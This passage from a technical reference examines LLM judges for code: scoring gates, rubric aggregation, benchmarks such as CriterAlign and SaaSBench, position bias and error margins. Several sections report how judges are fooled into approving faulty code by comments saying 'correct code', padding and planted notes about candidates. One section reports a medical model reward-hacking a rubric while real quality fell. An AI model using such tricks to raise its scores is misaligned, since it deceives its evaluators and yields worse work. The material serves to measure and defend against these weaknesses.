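The gate's drawback is that a small scoring error near the threshold can change the winner. If the judge had given B 0.6 on function instead of 0.5, B would have passed the gate and won 0.795 to 0.68. Two candidates that miss the threshold also both score zero, even if one nearly works.

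Gates are safer on single facts than on averages. "Choosing a genre updates the list" is either true or false, and B fails it however well the rest of the page works. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses this kind of gate for machining instructions, which must first pass a check that the cutting tool won't collide with or gouge anything. If they pass, 70% of the score depends on how much of the finished surface lies within 0.3 mm of the reference and 30% on how much lies within 2 mm.

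*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a more lenient gate. The total becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if at least two are only partly met. If "function" were the single essential criterion, B's 0.5 would count as partly met, and B would pass and win. But if "choosing a genre updates the list" were essential, B would score zero.

Where possible, a program should determine whether a candidate passes. With 128 attempts per problem, Fetanat's judge could barely distinguish differently trained versions of one model, but running their code separated them clearly.

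FrontierCode's blockers are gates too. Lu and colleagues publish both the score and the share of patches that clear every blocker, which helps readers distinguish a model whose patches often fail a blocker from one whose patches clear them all but score low. Epoch AI's chart shows only the score.

### Multiplying the scores

Multiplication seems like a compromise, since a low score pulls down the whole product without a sharp threshold. But the result depends on what is multiplied:

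| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.68 | 0.755 | B |
| Weighted sum, with a gate at 0.6 on function | 0.68 | 0 | A |
| Product of all four scores | 0.135 | 0.385 | B |
| Product with the weights as exponents | 0.656 | 0.723 | B |
| Function × weighted average of the rest | 0.48 | 0.46 | A |

Multiplying all four scores helps B because every low score reduces the product, and A has three mediocre ones. Multiplication keeps the other scores from outweighing function only when function is a separate factor, and even then A barely wins.

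Another option is to multiply the scores within small groups of yes-or-no criteria, so that a group earns its points only if every criterion in it holds. For the book review page, one group might require that the menu lists the genres, that choosing one updates the list, and that clearing the choice restores it. B would then get no credit for just having a menu.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested such groups by training models to answer medical questions. When the reward was a weighted sum, a small Qwen model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A sum can reward reminding someone to drink water as much as sending them to hospital, and the reminder is easier to learn. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria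 for the case.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also adds conditions that void a group, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. These results come from medicine, but a model trained against a code rubric could likewise learn to earn points for comments and tidy names while the filters in its code remain broken.

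### Prerequisites in SaaSBench

A single gate is too crude for a large system, where one failed feature shouldn't always wipe out the rest. Ren, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *SaaSBench*, use many small ones. They had coding agents build 30 business applications, including a community forum and a billing system, from requirements that averaged 4,363 lines. The benchmark, from May 2026, has 5,370 scored checks of three kinds:

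- **All or nothing.** The application earns the check's points only if every step succeeds. These checks cover matters such as permissions.
- **Partial credit.** The application earns points in proportion to the steps that succeed, so four out of five steps on a 5-point check earn 4 points.
- **Judged.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a score up to the check's maximum, for qualities that a program can't settle. On the forum's homepage, it gives up to 6 points for the list of topics, the navigation, the categories and a professional layout.

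The points all go into one total:

$$\text{task score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}}$$

The main result is the average score over the 30 tasks. Ren and colleagues call it pass@1 because each agent gets one attempt, but it measures the share of points earned rather than the share of problems solved.

Program checks and judge scores count toward the same total, so they can offset each other. The average check is worth 3.2 points, so a good homepage layout can make up for almost two failed checks on how the forum works. Ren and colleagues also calculate each score without the judged checks, which shows how much the score depends on the judge.

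The gates come from prerequisites. On the forum, the evaluator tests replies only if creating a topic worked, and tests topics only if creating an administrator account worked. If a prerequisite fails, the evaluator skips the checks that depend on it, gives them zero and keeps their points in the total. (If the judge model is unavailable, the evaluator instead removes the affected points from both parts of the fraction.)

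Skipping checks after an early failure makes the original fault easier to find, but the application still loses the points for every skipped check. It therefore loses points repeatedly for one failure, which Ren and colleagues say skipping avoids. An application that never starts loses nearly all the points, even though deployment checks carry only 3.7% of them. However, the gates are lenient about prerequisites, which count as passed if they earn any points.

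Prerequisites would correct one flaw in the rubric tree for the book review page. B passed "clearing the selection brings back every book" only by accident. If this check depended on a working filter, the evaluator would skip it, and B's score would fall from 81% to 69%. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) makes the same objection to simple sums, which ignore how the criteria depend on one another.

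Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code had the best result, 20.7%. Its scores in six areas, such as data and permissions, ranged from 2.7% to 22.8%, and their average weighted by points is only about 9%. The gap may arise because the agent did much better on small tasks, which count as much as large ones in the 20.7% average, but the paper doesn't explain it.

### CriterAlign's five steps

All these rules fix the trade-offs in advance. Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind WebDevJudge) argue that the right trade-off varies with the task. A large gap in correctness may outweigh several small advantages in style, while appearance may decide a web design task. Their method, CriterAlign (May 2026), therefore leaves the last step to a final judge, a language model that reads all the findings and answers A, B or tie. It has five steps:

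1. A model reads the request, both programs and any output or screenshots, and writes 16 to 20 criteria. At least half must concern differences that could affect which program a person prefers.
2. A judge compares the two programs on each criterion and answers A, B, tie or insufficient evidence.
3. When a criterion ends in a tie, a model splits it into up to two narrower ones. It discards any that repeat or contradict existing criteria, and the judge decides the rest.
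4. The judge repeats every comparison with the programs in the opposite order. A verdict stays only if it favours the same program both times, or is a tie or "insufficient" both times.
5. The final judge receives the request, the programs, the evidence and the remaining verdicts, and chooses.

For the book review pages, the findings might look like this:

| Criterion | Original order | Swapped order | Result |
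|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a genre updates the list | A | A | Kept |
| The page looks professionally designed | B | B | Kept |
| Variable names are clear | B | B | Kept |
| The reviews are easy to read | Tie | – | Split in two |
| – The text stands out from the background | B | B | Kept |
| – Each review is quick to scan | A | B | Dropped |

B leads by three verdicts to one, but the final judge should choose A. Under its instructions, the requested functions come first, a few important differences can outweigh many small ones, and it shouldn't simply follow the majority.

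The fourth step removes a large bias toward the program shown first. Before this step, the first program won 44.4% of the verdicts and the second won 31.5%. Afterwards, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%. According to the paper's text, the step removed 34% of the verdicts, but the published totals give a figure of 26%. Mittal and colleagues also found strong order effects. Accuracy on order-stable verdicts differed from overall accuracy by 8 to 24 points for general-purpose frontier models and by 10 to 45 points for models trained specifically as judges.

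### Guidance from past disagreements

CriterAlign also gives its models written guidance on what people tend to prefer. Li and colleagues set aside 20% of the BigCodeReward votes to write it. A monolithic judge chose between the programs in each pair and explained its choice. A second model then saw the person's vote, including any separate votes on aspects such as correctness and design, and wrote a likely reason for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two sets of reasons and summarized where they tended to differ.

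The result is one set of general guidance and one set for each of six task types. The models that write the criteria, judge them and reach the final verdict all receive the relevant guidance, and none needs retraining.

The guidance only partly supports the argument that trade-offs depend on the task. Under this guidance, the final judge should weigh "visual correctness and interactivity most heavily" for web development, but put correctness and efficiency first for scientific computing and problem solving. Appearance therefore counts for more on web pages, but nothing in the guidance gives it more weight than function. The guidance also groups appearance with interactivity, so it doesn't help with the book review pages, where B is better on one of these criteria and A on the other.

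Much of the task guidance is also generic. The guidance for web pages, creative coding and diagrams gives nearly the same advice about alignment, spacing and typography. The guidance for diagrams recommends checking for "smooth animations", which probably belongs with games, and the guidance for scientific computing suggests using screenshots to assess efficiency. Li and colleagues asked for 200 to 400 words per block, but most of the published blocks are under 100.

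Task guidance seems to help. The full method agrees with people 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.9% when the slot for that guidance is left empty.

### Results on BigCodeReward

Li and colleagues tested CriterAlign on the other 3,785 pairs, with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge. Always answering "A" would match 45.0% of the human votes. The monolithic judge matched 60.4%, while five versions of earlier pointwise rubric methods matched 48.1% to 55.0%. The method from *Rubric Is All You Need*, which was designed for marking student programs, scored lowest.

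The table starts with the best pointwise method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which splits broad criteria into narrower ones. It then shows the effect of each change.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Monolithic judge | 60.4% |
| RRD with pointwise verdicts | 55.0% |
| RRD with pairwise verdicts and a final judge | 61.8% |
| + splitting tied criteria | 62.2% |
| + general guidance | 63.6% |
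| + dropping verdicts that depend on order | 64.6% |
| + guidance for the type of task | 66.3% |

By far the largest gain comes from comparing the programs directly on each criterion. The pointwise methods asked only whether each program met a criterion. If both book review pages show ratings and have readable text, both get the same points even though one looks much better. A trivial criterion that only one page meets can then decide which page scores higher. In WebDevJudge, too, pointwise judging depended much more on the choice of criteria than pairwise judging did.

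The smaller gains are less certain. Li and colleagues report no error bars, but each percentage has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The 0.4-point gain from splitting ties amounts to only about 15 pairs.

Even without the criteria, guidance produces much of CriterAlign's improvement. Giving the monolithic judge both kinds of guidance raised its agreement from 60.4% to 64.4%, and the rest of CriterAlign added only another 1.9 points.

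The criteria mattered more on WebDevJudge. When Li and colleagues added guidance written from BigCodeReward, the monolithic judge improved from 65.0% to 67.7% and the pairwise method from 68.0% to 68.7%. Pointwise RRD again did worse than the monolithic judge, at 61.1%.

### Whether the final judge helps

The case for CriterAlign rests partly on the claim that a final judge can weigh findings better than a fixed formula can. Li and colleagues tested this claim only with pointwise verdicts. The table compares three ways of combining these verdicts, each applied to a plain list of generated criteria and to RRD with two versions of its prompts.

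| How the verdicts were combined | Plain list | RRD, first version | RRD, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 47.5% | 51.6% | 51.7% |
| Weights chosen by a model | 49.6% | 55.0% | 54.4% |
| Final judge | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.2% |

With the plain list, the final judge did slightly better than chosen weights, but it did worse with both versions of RRD, so these results don't show that a final judge combines findings better. There is no test of a weighted sum of the pairwise verdicts, perhaps counting A as 1, B as −1 and a tie as 0, so we can't tell whether CriterAlign needs a final judge or would do as well with simple arithmetic.

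The bottom row also suggests that poor findings can mislead a judge. The monolithic judge reached 60.4% with no findings. If the final judge in these tests also saw the programs, as CriterAlign's does, the pointwise verdicts made it several points worse.

### Better verdict, wrong reasons

Li and colleagues use a pair of programs, one written by Gemini 2.0 Flash and the other by o1, as an example of how CriterAlign improves on a monolithic judge. The task was to draw Rule 30, a pattern built row by row in which a cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its left and right neighbours.

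The monolithic judge chose Gemini's program because it was simpler and used plain text without colour codes. CriterAlign chose o1's, mainly because of its colours and the way it treated the edges of the grid. Neither explanation mentions that Gemini's program, as printed in the paper, draws the wrong pattern:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
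| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini's program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the eight entries in Gemini's table are wrong. Rule 30 should grow a single starting cell into a large irregular triangle, but Gemini's table only moves the cell one place to the right in each row, which draws a diagonal line. The table in o1's program is correct.

CriterAlign therefore chose the better program without reporting the best reason for choosing it. One of its criteria covered whether the program applied the rule consistently, but the explanation was about the edges. Another covered whether the user could change the grid size while the program was running. Neither program allows this, yet the judge favoured o1's with high confidence. Swapping the order of the programs doesn't catch such mistakes, because a judge can be wrong in the same way both times. A simple test of the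 eight cases would have found the real fault, and a gate could then have ruled out the faulty program.

### What the extra calls buy

The method needs roughly eight model calls per pair, compared with one for a monolithic judge. About three of these are used to split tied criteria and filter the results. That step processes the criteria in batches; processing them one at a time would take about 25 calls.

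The extra work helps weak judges most. Kimi-VL-A3B, a small model, rose from 46.5% to 60.7% with guidance written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen2.5-VL-32B achieves about the same in a single call. Gemma-4-31B rose from 57.7% to 63.7% with Claude's guidance and to 64.5% with its own, so the method doesn't need a stronger model to write the guidance.

Using a larger judge may be a simpler way to get the same improvement. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests on all of BigCodeReward, Qwen2.5-VL-72B matched 66.2% of the votes in one step when it saw the programs' output, about the same as CriterAlign with the 32B model. Li and colleagues tested no frontier model as a judge, so CriterAlign's gain might be much smaller with a model that already compares programs well.

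The guidance also may not suit other users. Apart from the WebDevJudge test, all the evidence comes from one collection of votes. The guidance and the test pairs come from random parts of that collection, so they share the same ten models and many of the same voters. A team whose users care more about maintainable code would need to collect its own votes, preferably with reasons written by the voters. It could then add the resulting guidance to a monolithic judge, which only lengthens the prompt, before deciding whether the other seven calls are worth paying for.

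## Testing the judge against human verdicts

Before relying on an LLM judge, a team can run it on pairs that people have already compared and count how often it agrees with them. One agreement rate can easily mislead, so a careful check has six steps:

1. Choose a benchmark whose task, evidence and labels resemble the intended use, or label a few hundred pairs from that use.
2. Run every pair in both orders and record how often the verdict changes.
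3. Count the ties, both the judge's and the people's, and report agreement with and without them.
4. Count the answers that contain no usable verdict.
5. Find out how often people agree with each other on such pairs, and what a judge that ignored the code would score.
6. Work out the margin of error before comparing any scores.

The first step matters because a good result on one benchmark often doesn't carry over to another. Mittal and colleagues found that Skywork Critic, a model trained for judging, scored highest among their judges on RewardBench, a general test, at 93.3%, but was only mid-range at predicting which completions and edits developers would choose.

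The fourth step can reveal a judge that hardly works. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) reports that a small general-purpose Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format on only about 44% of inputs, often writing until it ran out of space. A Qwen model specialized in code did so on about 99%. Long inputs also cause failures. Atla Selene 1, another judge in Mittal and colleagues' study, can read 4,096 tokens at once. It chose the developer's completion 47% of the time when the whole prompt fitted and 18% when it had to be cut.

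### Five benchmarks

*CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is the oldest of the five benchmarks compared here. It has 1,860 solutions that 16 models wrote for 457 programming problems, and the labels come from running tests. In the easiest setting, the judge decides whether a solution is correct, fails to compile or has some other error.

GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time, but answering "other error" every time would be right 81.2% of the time. The paper therefore also reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. Always answering "other error" gives a precision of 0.812 and a recall of 1 on that category, for an F1 of 0.896, and an F1 of zero on the other two, so its macro F1 is only 29.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best macro F1, 50.8%, although its accuracy was slightly below 81.2%.

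*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 5,352 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer to a task based on a programming contest problem. The judge compares two programs, two repairs of a faulty program, or two test cases with different expected outputs. It doesn't run any code and can't answer "tie".

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of 26 judges, averaging 82.1% over the three tasks. Models that reason at length before answering scored well above most others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not reason this way, averaged 59.1%. Training as a judge didn't necessarily help. RM-R1-32B, a reasoning model trained for judging, averaged 62.6%, while QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model of the same size, averaged 76.4%.

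The table compares these benchmarks with the three from earlier sections. The last column is the score of a judge that gives a fixed or random answer without looking at the code.

| Benchmark | Task | Source of labels | Evidence | Best score | Without looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeJudge-Eval | Classify one solution | Tests | Problem and code | 50.8% macro F1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 29.9% |
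| CodeJudgeBench | Pick the correct answer of two | Tests | Problem and both answers | 82.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 50% |
| BigCodeReward | Predict a vote: A, B or tie | Site users | Conversation, code and output | 66.2% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | About 45% |
| WebDevJudge | Pick the better web page, or tie | Experts with a rubric | Code and first screenshot | 70.3% (GPT-4.1) | 42.2% |
| TRACE, completions | Predict a developer's choice | Developers | Code around the cursor | 68.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 50% |
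| TRACE, chat | Predict a user's choice | Site users | Request and both replies | 67.4% (Atla Selene 1) | 50% |
| TRACE, edits | Predict a developer's choice | Developers | Instruction and file | 56.1% (Skywork Critic) | 50% |

The TRACE scores count only verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed.

All the models in the table date from 2024 or 2025. The scores on test-based labels are probably the most out of date, because current models are much better at finding bugs, judging by Claude Haiku 5.5's low error rates on circuit designs. Progress at predicting votes is less obvious. With ties excluded, Gemini 3 Flash reached 69.1% on Code Arena votes from July 2026, but that isn't directly comparable with results on WebDevJudge, whose expert labels are more consistent than users' votes.

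### What the labels measure

Test labels record whether the code passed, so a judge can match all of them unless the tests are faulty. A judge that could run the same tests would match them immediately. Even a judge that understands the code perfectly won't match every human vote, because each vote records one person's choice.

The two kinds of benchmark also contain different pairs. The two `is_even` functions from the start of this reference could never form a pair in CodeJudgeBench, because both pass their tests. Jiang and colleagues discard any problem for which all the sampled answers are right or all are wrong. Benchmarks built from human votes include many pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, so the voter has to choose between them based on clarity, appearance or something else that the tests don't measure.

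A judge could therefore score very well on CodeJudgeBench and still be no help in choosing between two working programs. Conversely, a judge that predicts users' preferences well might approve an attractive page with a broken filter. A team should choose test-based labels if it wants to catch bugs, and votes, preferably from its own customers, if it wants to predict which page those customers will like.

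WebDevJudge falls somewhere in between, because its labels come from people who used the pages but followed written rules.

In CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues define a program pair's difficulty by how many of the top judges got it right. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.9% of the easy pairs right and 62.2% of the hard ones, but the low score on hard pairs partly follows from that definition.

Picking a correct program from a larger set is also harder than judging pairs, because the judge must avoid every wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues gave the judge five candidate programs for each problem and counted a success only if it preferred a correct program to all the incorrect ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 81.9% of the time on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 42.5% of the time on its own programs, probably because their errors were subtler.

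### WebDevJudge's main result

Li and colleagues tested 17 models on the 654 pairs of web pages, using the five-point criteria. GPT-4.1 did best, agreeing with the labels on 70.34% of pairs in pairwise judging, compared with 84.56% for people. The table shows some of the other results, with ties included in the first two columns of scores. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

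| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise | Pairwise, without ties | Ties recognized, of 109 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% | 83.5% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.2% | 70.2% | 82.2% | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.9% | 69.0% | 80.7% | 11 |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.8% | 68.7% | 79.8% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 65.8% | 76.7% | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.0% | 54.7% | 58.5% | 39 |

Every model did worse in pointwise judging. Li and colleagues report an average difference of over 8 points, though the average calculated from all 17 models' scores is about 10. The ranking also changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best pointwise judge, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge on CodeJudgeBench, was near the bottom.

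GPT-4.1, the best judge in this test, made 194 mistakes when comparing pairs of pages, and 104 of them were on pairs that people had called a tie. If it had recognized every tie and changed nothing else, it would have scored 86%, slightly above the human figure. Its failure to recognize ties could therefore explain most of the gap between it and people.

The scoring method probably contributes to this, because a result counts as a tie only if the pages' totals over the 13 criteria differ by at most one point. Two pages that a person would call equal can easily be three points apart. A wider threshold would catch more ties but would also turn some correct choices into ties, so anyone who adjusts it should use different pairs from those in the final test.

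The gap between GPT-4.1 and people was about 10 points on games and apps, 14 on digital design, and 20 on the mixed category that includes simulations and clones of existing sites. Each category has only 207 to 225 pairs, so the differences between these gaps are uncertain.

### Working out the margin

If a judge agrees with people on a share p of n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

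$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 70% on WebDevJudge's 654 pairs, this gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{654}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 percentage points either way. The 14-point gap between GPT-4.1 and people is therefore real, at least for pairs like these. The difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 is a single pair, so their order means nothing.

TRACE's human figures are much less certain. Mittal and colleagues compared their annotators' majority choice with the original user's choice on 30 examples per setting. The two matched on 83.3% of completions (with a margin of error of about 13 points), 70.0% of chats (about 16 points) and 66.7% of edits (about 17 points).

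People probably do better than the best judge on completions, but the size of their lead is unclear. The paper reports a lead of 22.5 points over a reward model that scored 60.8%. The lead is about 15 points over Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 68.1% on order-stable verdicts. For edits, it is unclear from the data whether people do better, because they scored 66.7% with a margin of 17 points, and that range includes the best judge's 56.1%.

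Two judges tested on the same pairs need a slightly different calculation, because only the pairs on which exactly one of them is right can separate them. If there are d such pairs, the margin on the difference is at most about

$$\frac{1.96\sqrt{d}}{n}$$

With 100 such pairs out of 654, one judge would need a lead of about 3 points before anyone should believe it is better.

A team that labels its own pairs can use the first formula to decide how many it needs. At an agreement rate near 70%, 100 pairs give a margin of 9 points, and about 320 reduce it to 5. These figures assume the pairs are unrelated. Ten pairs from the same request provide less information than ten from different requests, so the true margin is wider when requests repeat.

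### When the order changes the verdict

Li and colleagues told the judges to ignore the order of the pages, then ran each pair in both orders to check whether order affected the verdicts. The table shows the results when the judges picked a winner or a tie without listed criteria.

| Judge | Same verdict both times | Shifted toward the first page | Shifted toward the second page |
|---|---|---|---|
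| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.6% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.1% | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.3% | 0.9% | 15.8% |

With the five-point criteria, consistency was similar, between 83.5% and 87.9%. The instruction clearly didn't remove the bias.

Comparing only the overall agreement rates for the two page orders would miss GPT-4.1's position bias almost completely. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on about one pair in six when the pages were swapped, nearly always in favour of the second page, yet its agreement with people differed by only 0.3 points between the two orders. The correct page is second about as often as it is first, so the bias helps on some pairs and hurts on others.

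The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge on both orders and call the result a tie if the verdicts conflict. Li and colleagues tried this with three judges and two kinds of guidance, and it lowered agreement with people in five of the six cases. For example, GPT-4.1's agreement when using the five-point criteria fell from 70.3% to 68.3%.

A little arithmetic explains why. Suppose a judge says A in one order and B in the other, and that people called a share t of such pairs a tie. On the rest, exactly one of the two verdicts matches the human choice, so a single run is right about half the time, or on (1 − t)/2 of all the conflicting pairs. Calling them all ties is right on t of them. The remedy therefore raises agreement only if

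$$t > \frac{1-t}{2}$$

which means that more than a third of the conflicting pairs must be real ties. Li and colleagues found that ties were no more common among these pairs than wins or losses, so the remedy couldn't be expected to help.

Running both orders is still worthwhile for a fair comparison of two systems, because it stops one system from gaining by always appearing second. It also shows which verdicts change with the order, and a team could send those pairs to a person. The same filter did help in CriterAlign, which applies it to single criteria instead of the overall verdict.

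### The cost of dropping unstable verdicts

Mittal and colleagues drop the conflicting pairs altogether in one of their two accuracy measures. The other measure appears to count them as wrong, since many of its scores are far below the 50% that guessing would reach. If so, dividing the second measure by the first gives the share of pairs on which the judge gave a usable, stable verdict. These are the figures for the best judge in each setting:

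| Setting and judge | Accuracy on stable verdicts | Overall accuracy | Implied share of stable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 55.6% | 82% |
| Edits, Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 32.0% | 57% |
| Chat, Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 24.4% | 36% |

Atla Selene 1 has the highest accuracy on stable verdicts in chat, but its verdicts are stable on only about 180 of 500 pairs and unusable on the rest. GPT-5 mini is slightly less accurate on stable verdicts, at 65.6%, but gives them on about 88% of pairs, so it would be much more useful in practice. An accuracy figure that excludes unstable verdicts should always come with the share of pairs that had stable ones.

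On CodeJudgeBench, moving the correct answer from one position to the other changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

Order effects do the most harm when a judge has to make several comparisons in a row. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B have similar accuracy when choosing between two programs, at 72.9% and 72.4%. But when they had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one among five attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, AceReason succeeded 29.9% of the time and Qwen3 37.2%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to AceReason's stronger position bias.

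Pointwise judging avoids position bias but is worse overall than pairwise judging. When Jiang and colleagues had ten models score each program separately on a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the correct and incorrect programs the same score about half the time.

### Comments, names and padding

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon and colleagues changed the appearance of programs without changing what they do. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 beginners' contest problems and one correct and one incorrect human solution to each, for a total of 2,000 programs. They removed all existing comments, then made one of six changes and asked a judge whether the program was correct. The table shows how often GPT-4o approved the Python programs.

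| Change to the program | Correct programs approved | Faulty programs approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| A comment that says "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| A comment that credits an expert | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| A comment that credits a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments that describe the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| One added function that nothing uses | 77.7% | 32.8% |

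Adding a two-word comment led judges to approve another 12% of the faulty programs. The effect on LLaMA-3.1-70B was about twice as large, at 25 points on faulty Python programs. Comments that described the wrong task had the largest effect in the other direction, changing accuracy by an average of 15.3 points across the judges and languages tested.

These shifts barely show in a single accuracy figure. With equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, GPT-4o's accuracy was 73.9% on the original code, 71.6% with the "correct code" comment and 71.5% with the misleading comments. The judge approved far more programs in one case and far fewer in the other, but the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out. A check of a pointwise judge should therefore report its approval rates for correct and faulty code separately.

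The oddest result is that random variable names made the judges more likely to approve code in 80% of the cases tested, even though a person would find `qkzlpbsidmsm` harder to follow than `i`. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, random two-letter names raised approval, and longer ones raised it further.

Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding several did. With eight, the programs were more than five times as long, and Gemini 2.0 Flash approved 53% of the faulty ones instead of 37%. Padding could therefore be an easy way for a model trained against such a judge to raise its score.

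The judges in this study date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer models may resist these tricks better. But larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. Misleading comments affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4o mini, and LLaMA-3.1-70B more than the 8B version.

A misleading comment is also a real fault, because it will confuse whoever maintains the code, and a judge scoring documentation should take marks off for it. But these judges had been asked only whether the program worked, so the comment should not have affected their verdict.

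### Remedies for misleading text

As a remedy, Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before it judged the Python programs. The average shift caused by the six changes fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on faulty programs, and from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. But accuracy on the unchanged programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because the judge rejected many more correct programs. It had to predict the results of its tests without running them, so a version that ran them might do better.

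Deleting comments before judging slightly lowered average accuracy when Jiang and colleagues tested 12 judges on ordinary answers, which contain no planted comments. The judges averaged 71.4% with the model's full answer, 70.3% with only the code, and 69.3% with the comments removed too. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, scoring 82.0% without the surrounding explanation and 80.6% with it.

Removing comments before judging may be worth the loss of a point or two if the code comes from a model that has learned to raise its scores with flattering comments. Removing them makes less sense when the rubric covers documentation. In that case, one judge could check function without the comments while another assesses the comments.

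### Notes about the candidates

Misleading text can also come from the prompt. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (not the group behind CodeJudge-Eval) added notes about the candidates to the CodeJudgeBench pairs, always favouring A. One note described A as a refined revision and B as the unrefined draft. The researchers tested each note twice, once with the correct answer as A and once with it as B.

This design separates better judgment from simple obedience. The table shows how accurately Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, compared programs.

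| Note about candidate A | Accuracy when A is correct | Accuracy when B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Refined for clarity and correctness | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Extended, highly detailed response | 30.4% | 72.1% |

With the note about A's confident tone, the model chose A about 92% of the time whether A was right or wrong, so it had practically stopped judging the code. The note about a detailed response made it less likely to choose A, whereas padding the code itself made Moon and colleagues' judges more favourable. Telling a judge that an answer is long evidently has a different effect from lengthening the answer.

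The notes also affected a GPT model, whose version the paper doesn't name. Its accuracy on programs rose from 80.0% to 89.2% when a note called the correct answer refined. To save money, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT only with the correct answer as A, so the rise doesn't show that the note made it a better judge. The Qwen results suggest that its accuracy would have fallen if the note had called the wrong answer refined.

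Teams can avoid most of this by removing model names, version histories and other people's opinions before the judge sees the candidates.

### Different designs with the same purpose

Judges also make mistakes when a page meets a requirement in an unexpected way. Besides the rating row labelled "Presentation", Li and colleagues describe a page that had to offer categories, including one called "Organization", but used different wording for the same thing. The human raters and GPT-4.1 accepted it, but DeepSeek-R1 and UI-TARS-1.5 didn't, although all of them were told to accept equivalent features.

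The instruction alone is evidently not enough for every judge. A team could test its judge by collecting a few dozen pages that meet a requirement in unusual ways and counting how many the judge rejects. General benchmarks contain too few such cases for the weakness to show up in the overall score.

### Preference for a judge's own output

A judge may also favour code written by the same model, which would be a serious problem for a company that uses its own model to compare itself with competitors. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks came from Epoch AI's own work, so the effect could be larger or smaller in code grading.

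Zhao and colleagues tested a narrow form of self-preference by telling the judge that A came from its own model family. This label lowered the GPT model's accuracy by 0.1 points on programs, 0.8 on repairs and 2.9 on test cases, so there was no sign that it favoured A. But the test measures only the effect of the label. A model might still prefer its own code because the style is familiar, or because it makes the same mistake when judging as it did when writing.

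CodeJudgeBench can't show whether a judge favours its own model's code, because both answers in a pair come from the same model. A suitable test would pair a model's code with another model's code of known quality, then compare the verdicts of several judges. If one judge chooses its own model's code much more often than the other judges choose that same code, and people agree with the other judges, it is probably biased towards that code.

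Using a judge from a different company is a sensible precaution. A panel of judges from several companies would also reduce the effect of any one model's favouritism, but it may not bring the verdicts much closer to people's. In WebDevJudge's pairwise tests, the models usually agreed with each other on more than 75% of pairs, and often on more than 80%, while none agreed with people on much more than 70%. The models evidently make many of the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake most of the panel makes.
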